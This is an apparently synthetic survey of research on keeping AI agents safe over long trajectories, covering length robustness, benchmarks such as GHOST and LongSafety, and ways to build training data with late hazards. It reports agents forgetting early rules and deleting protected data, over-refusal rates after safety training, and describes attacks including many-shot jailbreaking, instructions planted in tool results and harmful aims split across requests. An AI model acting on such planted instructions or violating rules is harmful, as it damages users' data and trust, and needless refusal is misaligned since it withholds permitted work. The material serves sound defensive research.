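# Training AI agents to stay safe over long trajectories

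## What it means for safety to hold over a long trajectory

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command or searching a mailbox, and reading the result before choosing the next. Each action and its result form a step. A trajectory is the full sequence of instructions, actions and results in one run. The model's context is the text it reads before producing its next output, and developers measure it in tokens, which are words and word fragments. Each new result is added to the context, so the context grows as the agent works. Rodríguez Salgado (2026) describes production agents whose logs span many turns and often several sessions.

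A hazard is a point in a trajectory where an available or requested action would violate a safety requirement. For example, an agent with access to a mailbox encounters a hazard when it could delete messages without the approval its user asked for. The depth of a hazard is its distance from the start of the trajectory, in steps or tokens. Some hazards develop only over several steps. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) describes a command-line agent that creates an empty script or changes the script's permissions, actions that look harmless individually.

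Safety tests have mostly placed the hazard at or near the start of a short run, but agents in practical use now run for much longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model the company used internally for long-running tasks failed in ways its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then restored it in limited form after building new evaluations, changing the training and adding monitoring of whole trajectories.

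### The training methods in outline

Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which the model learns to reproduce target outputs. A developer supplies a context and the text that should follow it, and the procedure adjusts the model's weights to make that text more probable. For target tokens y₁ to y_T it minimises

−Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | all text before yₜ),

where mₜ is the loss mask, equal to 1 for tokens that the model should learn to produce and 0 for tokens that it should only read. In agent training the mask usually excludes tool results, because the environment wrote them. A developer can also mask the agent's own early steps, so that only the response at a late hazard trains the model. Masked tokens remain in the context and still affect the prediction.

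Reinforcement learning trains a model on its scored outputs, without needing target text. The model generates trajectories, known as rollouts, and a scoring rule gives each a reward. The update then makes a rollout's tokens more probable if it scored above a baseline and less probable if it scored below. The difference from the baseline, called the advantage, also sets the size of the change. Training is on-policy when the current model generates the outputs it learns from, which helps because the training data then includes the model's own mistakes.

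Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, computes its baseline from a group of rollouts that the model generates from one starting point. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of four rollouts finish safely and score 1, while one deletes a protected file and scores 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each safe rollout then gets an advantage of about +0.58, and the violating one gets about −1.73. If all four get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. This is a problem for hazards that appear late in a trajectory, because many groups may contain no rollout that reaches the hazard and fails there. Basic GRPO also assigns the same advantage to every token in a rollout, regardless of when the violation occurred.

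### Length robustness and the total risk of a run

Length robustness means that an agent's safe behaviour in a given situation does not weaken as the preceding trajectory grows. An evaluator can test for it by placing the same hazard, with the same request, tools and permissions, after benign histories of different lengths. Let v(h, L) be the violation rate at hazard h after a benign history of length L. The agent is length-robust over a range of lengths if v(h, L) equals v(h, 0), within sampling error, for every L in that range.

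A test of length robustness needs both conditions, the benign history and the matched hazard. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) compares the same 180 scenarios under limits of four and ten turns, and the share of unsafe episodes rises from 43.3% to 49.4%. But an adaptive attacker fills those turns, so the longer runs contain more attempts at manipulation as well as more text. Even if the rise is real, it may be weak evidence about length robustness.

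Length-robustness only compares an agent's safety at different depths of a trajectory. An agent that violates its instructions in half of all cases at every depth is length-robust, and so is an agent that refuses every request. A useful test must therefore also measure the absolute violation rate and the share of legitimate work completed.

Even a low, constant rate of violations produces a substantial risk over a long trajectory. If an agent violates a requirement with probability p at each step, independently of earlier steps, the probability of at least one violation in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, this probability is about 5% over 50 steps and about 39% over 500, even though the agent is no more likely to fail at any given step. Keeping the total risk at 5% over 500 steps would require a per-step rate of about 0.01%. Loss of length robustness increases the risk further. If the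 rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% for the second half of the 500 steps, the total risk rises from 39% to about 53%.

Training has two separate targets, a low rate of violations per step and a rate that stays low late in the run. The total number of violations per run doesn't separate the two. OpenAI observes that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities for unwanted actions, which can raise the total even if the rate stays low.

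### When an eventual violation becomes almost certain

The calculation above assumes independent steps with a fixed rate. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove a version that needs neither assumption. They count safety-critical opportunities, the moments at which a violation could occur, in place of raw steps. Let hₖ be the probability of a violation at opportunity k, given the whole history so far and given that no violation has yet happened. Suppose that hₖ is always at least some number εₖ. The probability of surviving n opportunities is then at most

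(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − εₙ) ≤ exp(−(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ)).

If the sum of the εₖ grows without limit, the right-hand side goes to zero, and a violation eventually occurs with probability one. This happens with a constant floor of 0.1%, and it can also happen with a floor that shrinks slowly. With εₖ = 1/(k + 1), for example, the floor falls towards zero, yet the chance of getting through n opportunities without a violation is at most 1/(n + 1).

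A positive risk every time is not enough to make an eventual violation certain. Shen and colleagues give the counterexample of independent risks equal to 2⁻ᵏ (50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on), whose sum is finite. An agent with those risks has about a 29% chance of never committing a violation. The theorem therefore applies only if residual risk persists, and whether it persists in a given agent is an empirical question. Resetting the context or restating the rules can break this condition. The theorem does not require the context to grow, so it also applies to an agent whose risk is small and stays the same however long the context gets.

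*SafetyDrift* (2026) models agent runs as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one, and concludes that without supervision, all the agents in its experiments eventually reach a violation. That conclusion follows from the set-up if violation is the only state the chain cannot leave and every other state can lead to it. The more informative finding is that only some categories of task have sharp points of no return.

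### GHOST, measured

Shen and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how often GHOST ("Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns") occurs. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to delete a data file but to back it up first. They then have a friendly conversation about Kyoto, Japanese writing and architecture, after which the user asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file. This last message repeats the backup rule in half of the conditions, while in the other half the rule appears only in the original request. The benchmark has 103 such scenarios across six domains, including email, finance and file handling. Each scenario has a version with a short history and one with a long history of 6,000 to 6,176 tokens, and the researchers ran every condition five times per model.

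A GHOST event occurs when, after the long history, the agent completes the task safely if the rule is repeated but unsafely if it is not. This happened for GPT-5.5 in 11.5% of 515 matched pairs (95% interval 6.4% to 17.1%). The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model completed the task unsafely, and the last column shows each model's GHOST rate.

| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated | GHOST rate |
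|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 | 6.8 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 8.5 |

The GHOST rate compares two long histories, whereas length robustness depends on the change from a short history to a long one when the user does not repeat the rule. GPT-5.5 clearly fails on this second comparison, going from 1.0% to 12.4%. Qwen-3.6 goes only from 5.8% to 9.5%, so its GHOST rate of 9.1% overstates the effect of length. When the user repeats the rule, length makes no difference to GPT-5.5. A long history seems to impair the use of a rule stated far back, but not the ability to act safely on a rule stated recently.

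These tests measure agent safety, since the agents called tools and the researchers checked the resulting actions and files. But six thousand tokens is a small fraction of what current models accept, and the intervening text is chat, with no tool calls or results. A trajectory of several hundred working steps might weaken the rule's effect further, or might preserve it by giving the agent chances to apply it.

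### Padding, capability and relevance

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) uses much longer contexts. It pads AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools, with up to 200,000 extra tokens. The four models tested were GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast, all from 2025.

With more padding, refusal rates rose for one model and fell for another. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of random padding. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout.

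Over the same range, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. An agent that can no longer finish a task will also do less harm, so the first change doesn't show a gain in safety and the second isn't simply a loss. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the late refusals. They also found that some refusals came after the agent had already made tool calls, when part of the harm may already have been done.

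On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano kept most of its performance when the padding was unrelated fiction, somewhat less with topical encyclopaedia text, less again with random tokens, and least with descriptions of other tasks. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, padding between the task description and the agent's work degraded performance faster than padding before the description. The refusal figures above come from tests with padding after the description. This arrangement resembles a long run in which the original instructions are far back in the context, while padding before the description resembles a new request at the end of a long session.

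*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an older comparison that gives more weight to content, tested 16 models of the 2024 generation on 1,543 tasks. Each task paired a long document, 5,424 words on average, with an instruction likely to elicit harmful text. (A separate training dataset has the same name.) The models answered questions, summarised and rewrote text, but did not act as agents. All of them gave far fewer safe answers with the document than without it, though the scoring method accounts for part of that gap. A long-context case counted as safe only if the model answered safely both with the instruction before the document and with it after, whereas a short case needed only one safe answer.

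In a follow-up experiment, Lu and colleagues held length fixed and varied the content. Four models were least safe with a document relevant to the instruction, and random words reduced safety about as little as irrelevant documents did. In a second experiment, they varied the length, starting with the most relevant paragraphs and adding less relevant ones. The Llama 3.1 models grew steadily less safe as the text lengthened. The safety of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply with the first 500 words and hardly changed after that, which suggests that relevance mattered more than length for these two models.

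*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studies agents that store records of past tasks and reuse them. With total context length held constant, the agents became less safe only when the context included those records.

### Newer measurements, and a result with the opposite sign

The experiments in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) match the definition of length robustness most closely, and in them safety improved as sessions got longer. Seven open-weight models received 400 harmful requests, either at the start of a session or after completing 1 to 20 ordinary tool-use tasks. Every model was safer after 20 tasks than at the start. The share of requests on which Llama-3.1-8B acted safely rose from 5.7% to 57.8%, and for the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 it rose from 82.9% to 91.8%. On AgentHarm, the benchmark that Hadeliya and colleagues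 had padded, the average gain was 23 points.

Lost capability does not explain this gain in safety, because scores on two tests of ordinary tool use did not fall on average. Sun and colleagues replaced parts of the history and found that the ordinary requests contributed more to the gain than the agent's own replies. They conjecture that a run of tasks activates an "agent persona" that the system prompt alone does not. Whatever the mechanism, a short test would understate how safe such a model is.

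This result may differ from GHOST's because the two studies test different hazards. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, the harmful request comes last in the context, and the agent can recognise it as harmful from its wording. In the GHOST scenarios, the final request looks innocent, and the obvious action is wrong only because of a rule given much earlier. It seems reasonable to expect length to hurt mainly when safety depends on distant text, though neither study compared openly harmful requests with innocent-looking ones that an earlier rule governs.

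In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models a list of rules at turn 2 of a debugging session and tested compliance at six points between turns 5 and 25, in contexts of up to about 35,000 tokens. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it still included a required incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B's compliance barely declined. The rules concerned formatting, so compliance was easy to check, but the results don't show whether a ban on disclosing passwords would fade at the same speed.

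In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave tools such as zooming to models that answer questions about images. With tools, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to refuse 25.5% of harmful requests, up from 20.8% without them, and GPT-5.4 failed to refuse 16.8%, up from 14.6%. Failures became more frequent with each further tool call. That trend by itself is weak evidence that additional calls cause failures, since a model that decides to refuse at once has no reason to call a tool. Their other experiment is more persuasive because repeating the original request and image just before the final answer made every model refuse more often. The trajectories were very short, often only a few calls.

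*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) found that the strongest recent models, GPT 6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5, avoided prohibited actions in 96% to 99% of the simulated company tasks that tested for them. Most requests allowed at most 12 rounds of model output. The benchmark grades "distance" by how many records the agent must look up and combine, so its results give a high baseline for short runs but don't test whether safety holds over longer ones. In long runs in actual use, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions. Training them to remember instructions on long rollouts produced a model that stayed aligned for longer.

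### What training can change

Developers can change the training data, the reward, and how closely the model's behaviour in long contexts matches its behaviour in short ones. Changing the data means adding long, otherwise harmless trajectories in which a hazard appears late. These can serve as targets for supervised fine-tuning or as starting points for rollouts. A model trained only on hazards near the start of a trajectory has no practice handling one at step 400.

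When a model learns from its own runs, rewarding only task success can make it less safe. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), the base model safely completed 72.9% of attempts at a set of tasks under restricted permissions. The figure was 25.0% after training on task reward alone and 91.7% after training that also penalized trajectories with violations. The comparison varied permissions but not history length. Over long runs, a penalty must also remain effective when the violation comes late, and it must reach the steps that caused the violation.

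Consistency training teaches a model to respond alike to two inputs that differ only in something that should not matter, in this case the length of the benign history. The method suits a model like GPT-5.5 in the GHOST experiments, which behaved safely after a short history and less safely after a long one. However, it copies the model's short-context behaviour to long contexts even when that behaviour is the less safe of the two, as it was for the models that Sun and colleagues tested.

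## Fine-tuning on long inputs that contain harm

One way to make a model safe on long inputs is to fine-tune it on long inputs that contain harm, each paired with a safe response. These examples take more work to build and more compute to train on than short ones. An easier method is to mix short safety examples, which teach the model what to refuse, with ordinary long examples, which teach it to handle long text. This works only if the model's safety on short inputs carries over to long ones without training on long harmful inputs.

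General alignment seems to carry over from short training examples to long tasks. The *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) describes models trained on pairs of better and worse answers, none longer than 8,192 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on long-context tasks still rose from 7.32 to 8.08, and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 8.56 to 8.76. *When Long Helps Short* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which adding long synthetic instructions to short fine-tuning data brought no further gain on long tasks. Both results concern the general quality of answers rather than safety specifically.

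A model's safety on short inputs is a poor predictor of its safety on long ones. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered safely in 74.2% of cases when it saw only the instruction, the second-best result among eight open models. That fell to 13.4% with a long document, the largest drop of any model. Qwen2.5-7B, the best of the eight on instructions alone, fell from 76.6% to 19.1%. The stricter scoring of long cases inflates these drops, but it doesn't explain why the ranking changed so much.

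### The LongSafety training set

*LongSafety: Enhance Safety for Long-Context LLMs* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same two models to test whether safety examples must be long. Its training set, which shares only its name with the benchmark by Lu and colleagues, has 17,000 samples averaging 40,900 tokens. Each sample has a long context, a query and a safe response. The samples cover eight tasks, grouped into three categories by where the harm lies.

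In five tasks, the context is harmless and the risk lies in the query. For most of these, Huang and colleagues started with a question and found text to go with it. They paired medical exam questions with textbook chapters, and legal questions with web pages the questioners had linked to. For general safety questions, they used a model to extract keywords and added the matching Wikipedia introductions. The fifth task places 10 to 30 unrelated everyday conversations before one that raises a safety issue. It most resembles an agent encountering a hazard after a long harmless history, although it contains no tool calls.

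For two tasks, the researchers wrote harmful statements by hand and inserted them into harmless text of 4,000 to 100,000 tokens, at positions spaced 5% apart. The first pairs a question about the inserted statement with a safe reply as the target. In the second, the text also contains descriptions of good deeds, and the model must list only the crimes.

In the last task, the whole context consists of harmful conversations with unsafe replies, and the target is a safe reply to the final request. Huang and colleagues had trouble collecting such material and acknowledge that the set contains too little of it.

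The researchers trained the models for 1,000 steps with eight samples per step, so they used at most 8,000 samples. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 steps. The researchers also capped inputs at 32,000 tokens. The average sample is longer than that, so they must have shortened or dropped many of them.

### The same answers with and without their contexts

To separate the effect of length from the effect of the questions, Huang and colleagues made a second version of the training set. It keeps every query and response but removes the long context. Where an example contains a series of conversations, it keeps only the last one. They mixed each version in equal parts with LongAlign, a set of ordinary long instructions and answers. For comparison, they did the same with two established short safety datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails.

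They then tested the models on LongSafetyBench, their own set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions averaging 41,900 tokens. A typical question offers an answer that misses the task, one that misses the relevant information, one that shows awareness of the risk but is still unsafe, and a safe one. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the safe answer, with inputs capped at 32,000 tokens.

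| Safety data, mixed with ordinary long examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| BeaverTails | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| LongSafety without its contexts | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| LongSafety with its contexts | 54.5 | 63.7 |

Fine-tuning on the short LongSafety questions, without their long contexts, delivered 64% of the full safety gain for Llama-3.1-8B and 62% for Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the contexts contributed a further 4.1 and 4.6 points. Replacing the established safety datasets with the short questions helped about as much as adding the contexts did, and for Qwen2.5-7B it helped more. Huang and colleagues conclude that short safety data plus ordinary long data cannot produce long-context safety, but these results support only a weaker claim. A developer with a small budget would do well to improve the questions first.

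Even the 4 to 5 points may overstate what length contributes. When the harm is inside the context, removing the context also removes the harm. A model trained on the short version of the crime-listing task learns to list crimes from a text it cannot see, which is poor training at any length. A fairer control would keep the harmful passage and delete only the text around it. The comparison also lacks a model trained on LongAlign alone, though the small gains with HH-RLHF suggest that ordinary long data contributed little by itself. Some of the gap may be noise, since each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points with 1,000 questions and the researchers report no repeated training runs. The gap is more believable because it appears in both models.

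Training on long inputs improved scores on short inputs more than training on short ones did. Huang and colleagues tested the models on the more adversarial portion of SALAD-Bench, a benchmark of short harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.9 before training, 13.8 after training on the short versions and 33.7 after training on the long ones. For Qwen2.5-7B the scores were 7.3, 14.7 and 35.7. If the long contexts had only accustomed the models to length, they should not have helped on short requests. Perhaps the models learned to detect harm in more varied contexts.

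*LongGuard* (2026) examines safety classifiers, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe. These classifiers can miss unsafe content in long contexts. If a model that writes answers has the same weakness, it may need long training examples to practice spotting harm in long text, because short examples cannot provide that practice.

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned one base model on five datasets and found that long data made it rely more on information in its context, while short data made it rely more on what it had learned in earlier training. Mixing the two reduced both biases. The datasets differed in content as well as length, and the tests measured capability rather than safety. Relying more on context could help or harm safety, because the model might follow a rule from the start of a session more reliably but might also be more influenced by a harmful document.

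### Results beyond the training length

Huang and colleagues also trained six models on LongSafety alone, without LongAlign, and tested them with the input limit raised to 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Each cell shows the percentage of safe choices before and after training.

| Model | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2 → 50.6 | 48.8 → 52.2 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.8 → 52.2 | 44.3 → 51.9 | 43.7 → 52.1 |
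| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4 → 66.5 | 49.8 → 64.8 | 49.6 → 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.7 → 42.8 | 37.4 → 44.9 | 37.3 → 45.5 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 40.9 → 47.2 | 40.2 → 46.2 | 40.4 → 46.0 |
| InternLM3-8B | 48.4 → 56.3 | 48.8 → 56.0 | 49.2 → 56.7 |

Five of the six models kept most or all of their gain at the longer settings. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose gain shrank from 7.4 points to 3.4 and then to 1.4, which is within sampling error.

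The longer settings are probably a weaker test than they look. At the 32,000-token setting, the researchers cut the middle out of any question that was too long. If they also treated 64,000 and 128,000 as limits, many questions were identical at both, because the average question has only 41,900 tokens. This would explain why the last two columns are so similar. It may also explain why Llama-3.1-8B, before any training, scored higher at the longer settings than at 32,000, since cutting out the middle can remove the passage a question is about. The figures show that the gains survive on somewhat longer inputs, but they provide little evidence about safety after a full 128,000 tokens.

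Llama-3.2-3B improved overall, but its score fell from 52.5% to 43.5% on questions with harm in part of the context, and from 53.9% to 49.6% on the five benchmark tasks that the training set covers. The paper's text nevertheless describes improvement in every category for every model. Most of the models gained more on the five tasks that were absent from training. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, rose from 46.4% to 69.4% on those tasks but only from 59.0% to 62.2% on the five that training covered. Memorised task formats therefore can't account for the overall improvement.

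### What a multiple-choice test can miss

Choosing a safe answer from a list is easier than writing one. In an example from Huang and colleagues' results, a self-described security analyst asks about common hacking techniques. After training, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B decline in exactly the same words because they picked the same answer option. Lu and colleagues object to LongSafetyBench on these grounds, and in their own test they had models write full responses. Nobody has reported how Huang and colleagues' trained models would do on that test.

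The benchmark also counts correct answers to medical exam questions as safe responses, so part of the score measures knowledge. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on long inputs with short outputs. Their models took no actions, so the results don't show how an agent would behave hundreds of steps into a task. Hadeliya and colleagues found that agents' refusal rates can rise or fall as the context grows, so an improvement in question answering may not carry over to agents.

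The study includes no dedicated test of over-refusal, which means refusing acceptable requests. Only the crime-listing task has an answer option that explicitly marks refusal as excessive caution. In several other tasks a plain refusal counts as the safe choice, so a model that became too cautious could gain points. Excessive caution might also explain why Llama-3.2-3B did worse when only part of the context was harmful, but the paper gives no scores for individual tasks that could confirm this. All six models improved on LongBench, a test of ordinary long-document work, which is indirect evidence that they didn't learn to refuse long inputs in general, since that would have lowered their scores.

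Other safety training has made models refuse many more harmless prompts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests two versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, both trained with safety methods designed for such models. Both versions refused every harmful request that the context stated directly, but they were less reliable when they had to infer the harmful aim from scattered fragments. They also refused 36.4% and 41.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original model. Training on harm stated in a single place may therefore make a model less useful without teaching it to reliably refuse when the harm emerges only from several parts of a long input.

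### Starting level and rate of decline

Training can improve safety on long inputs in two ways. It can raise the level from which safety starts, or it can slow the decline as the context grows. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), separated the two for contexts filled with examples of unsafe behaviour. They measured how unlikely a model was to give a harmful response, using the average negative log-probability of that response, so that higher values are safer. With n unsafe examples in the context, this value followed

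L(n) = C·n^(−α) + K.

C sets the starting level, α sets the rate of decline, and K is a floor that L approaches as n grows. When K is zero, L falls to a danger threshold T at n = (C/T)^(1/α). If α is 0.25, doubling C lets the model withstand 16 times as many unsafe examples, which is a large but finite improvement. Only a rate near zero, or a floor above the threshold, protects the model at every length.

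Ordinary safety training, whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, raised the starting level but left the rate almost unchanged. Anil and colleagues got the same result when they trained specifically on safe responses to contexts of this kind. By contrast, Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that fine-tuning on safe behaviour in contexts containing unsafe examples effectively neutralised the effect of longer contexts.

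Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that one model of the family, Llama-3.1-8B, was still highly vulnerable despite that protection. They fine-tuned it again on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations. In the harmful examples, they computed the training loss only on the final safe response. At the greatest length tested, about 8,000 tokens, the share of appropriate responses rose from about 55% to 98% on one set of harmful questions. The rate of decline also fell, in some cases to zero, contrary to what Anil and colleagues had found.

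Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to their training data, which presented the unsafe examples in several formats. The range of lengths may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on contexts with up to 10 unsafe examples and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery tested with at most 48, which their training had already covered. Flattening the decline is easier within the trained range than beyond it. A decline remained on one of Ackerman and Panickssery's four test sets, and they projected that harmful answers would begin at around 32,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B accepts inputs that long, so the projection could be checked directly.

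Their training did not make the model refuse more harmless requests. Over-refusal fell on OR-Bench, a test that includes harmless prompts that look harmful, but those prompts were short. In long, friendly conversations, the trained model never answered inappropriately, but two judge models preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one.

These experiments increase the number of unsafe examples along with the length, so they don't predict what a long benign history will do. They are more relevant to an agent that has already made mistakes, because its earlier violations stay in the context. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes a similar pattern in chat. Under pressure from a persistent user, the share of safe responses fell from nearly 100% at the start to about 45% by the eleventh level of depth. In longer conversations,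 the user's messages later became safer, but the model's replies did not recover to the same degree. The model's own earlier unsafe replies may be part of the reason, though the experiment does not isolate their effect. If so, training needs contexts in which the model has already behaved badly and must stop, which is the category where LongSafety has the least data.

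## Building agent trajectories with a hazard late in a benign task

Long documents and conversations can teach a model to answer safely, but an agent must also act safely. It needs training examples in which the context is full of its own commands and their results from many earlier steps, and the next action could do harm. Ordinary logs probably contain few such examples, so developers have to build them.

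### The construction procedure

The developer starts with a benign trajectory that ended in success, because a model trained on a failed run might learn to stop when the work is going badly. Ideally, the trajectory comes from the model being trained, so that the history resembles those the model will encounter in use.

The developer next chooses the step at which the hazard will appear and keeps everything before it as the prefix. This step should vary across the training set, which should also include benign trajectories of equal length. Otherwise the model may learn that a long context means danger.

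The hazard has to fit the files, tools and results in the prefix. If an agent has spent 100 steps formatting a spreadsheet, it can easily reject an order to wipe a hospital database just because the order is out of place. The hazard can arrive in a user's message, a file, a tool's description or a tool's result. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a similar procedure, in which a language model writes a benign trajectory, inserts a risk into one of its components and writes the safe decision.

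The target is the action the agent should take next. A person can write it, or a model can propose several candidates for a checker to filter. The action should continue any part of the task that is still permitted, because a model trained only on refusals will learn to refuse.

The loss mask then excludes the history, so the loss covers only the safe action. Suppose the agent wrote about 100 tokens at each of 179 earlier steps, and the safe action takes 60. If the loss covered all the agent's own tokens, the safe action would account for only about 0.3% of them.

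Finally, the developer checks that the trajectory is coherent. In *AgentDoG 1.5*, a program checks the format of tool calls and whether references point to things that exist, and a model judges whether each step follows from the last. The history must also end before the harm occurs, so that a safe next action can still prevent it.

### What the model must learn from different hazards

An agent can recognise a single late hazard from the latest result alone. For example, at step 180 the agent opens a web page with instructions to email a password file to a stranger. The model has to learn to judge that result as carefully as it would at step 1.

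A rule is harder to follow when it is given early but doesn't matter until late in the task, as in the GHOST scenarios. The model has to find the rule in much earlier text and apply it to an action that looks ordinary.

A harmful aim can also be split across individually harmless requests. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for one function that returns the text of a delete command and another that returns the address of the whole file system. The user then asks the agent to join the two outputs and run the result. The model has to identify what the combined command does before running it.

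Each type of hazard needs its own control example. For a single late hazard, the developer can shorten the history and keep the hazard. For a rule given early in the trajectory, the developer keeps the history and removes the rule. For a harmful aim split into pieces across the trajectory, the developer changes one piece so that the whole becomes harmless. A model trained only on single late hazards can succeed by inspecting just the latest result, so it may never learn to check the earlier history.

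### A rule at step 2 and a cleanup at step 180

Suppose an agent is repairing a company's monthly sales report. At step 2 it asks which databases it may change. The user replies that it may change staging, a test copy, but must not modify production data. From step 3 to step 178 the agent corrects queries, runs tests and loads sample rows into staging. It reads from production but never writes to it.

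At step 179 the agent opens the release checklist. The last item is a cleanup command:

`./cleanup.sh --older-than 30d --env staging,production`

The agent read this script at step 64, so the context shows that it deletes old rows and that it accepts a single database name. Deleting old rows is routine, and the checklist doesn't mention the user's rule. An agent that has lost track of step 2 would run the command as written. The target for step 180 is:

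```
Reasoning: The user told me not to modify production data, and this
command would delete rows there. I can still clean up staging.
Command: ./cleanup.sh --older-than 30d --env staging
```

The loss mask is 0 for everything through the result of step 179 and 1 for the reasoning and command at step 180. The developer may also train on the next step, in which the agent reports that it cleaned up staging, explains why it left production alone, and asks whether the user wants to authorise the rest.

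Refusing the whole checklist would also protect production, but it would leave permitted work undone. Asking for approval before doing anything would delay a cleanup the user has already allowed.

In the control example, the user's reply at step 2 permits changes to both databases, and the correct action is to run the original command. The developer can also make the same hazard appear at step 20 by removing steps that no later step depends on, but must keep the rule, the script and the checklist. Testing length robustness requires varying the hazard's depth while keeping the hazard the same, and a set of such versions does this.

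### Where the safe action comes from

*SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates both the hazard and the safe action automatically. A model writes a user instruction from a set of tools and a type of harm, such as data loss. An agent begins the task, a second model simulates the tools' results, and a third judges each proposed action. The run stops at the first unsafe action, and everything before it becomes the prefix. The agent then tries again, with written feedback after each unsafe attempt, until the judge accepts an action or ten attempts have failed. Fine-tuning trains the agent to produce the accepted action directly. Generating an instruction and its prefix costs about $0.10.

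One published example resembles the cleanup case. A user asks the agent to move some files, one of which has the same name as a file in the destination folder. The trained agent checks for duplicates before moving anything. In another example, about deleting notes, the trained agent writes in its reasoning that it will confirm with the user, but then ends the run with an empty answer, leaving the notes intact without asking the user.

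Dai and colleagues trained agents on harmful aims spread over several requests. They ran agents on 55 file-handling tasks and cut each trajectory just after the final request, before the agent responded. This gave 78 prefixes, and they discarded two in which the harm had already happened. To get a safe action, they stated the whole harmful aim openly in a single request, where it is easier to recognise, and sampled eight responses from the same model. They kept responses that clearly declined and correctly ended the run, then paired them with the original prefixes. After further filtering, 36 safety examples remained, along with 20 benign ones.

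The method, called trajectory-conditioned action generation, leaves the agent's weights unchanged. It trains an encoder that reads the trajectory before each action and produces eight vectors to append to the agent's input. The loss covers the safe final action, with four times the normal weight on the first 16 tokens of its reasoning and on the tokens that end the run. On benign examples, a separate penalty keeps the agent's output probabilities close to the original ones.

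The table shows how often attacks succeeded on 295 tasks from eight tool domains that the training did not include.

| Agent | Without the encoder | With the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 6.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 6.8% |

These are large gains from 36 examples, on tests that measure agent safety directly. The agents also made no unnecessary refusals on 50 benign tasks, although zero in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The gains were much smaller on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in tool results. The attack success rate against Qwen3.5-9B fell only from 20.7% to 13.1% on that benchmark. Practice at combining scattered requests seems to help less with a hazard that arrives in a single tool result.

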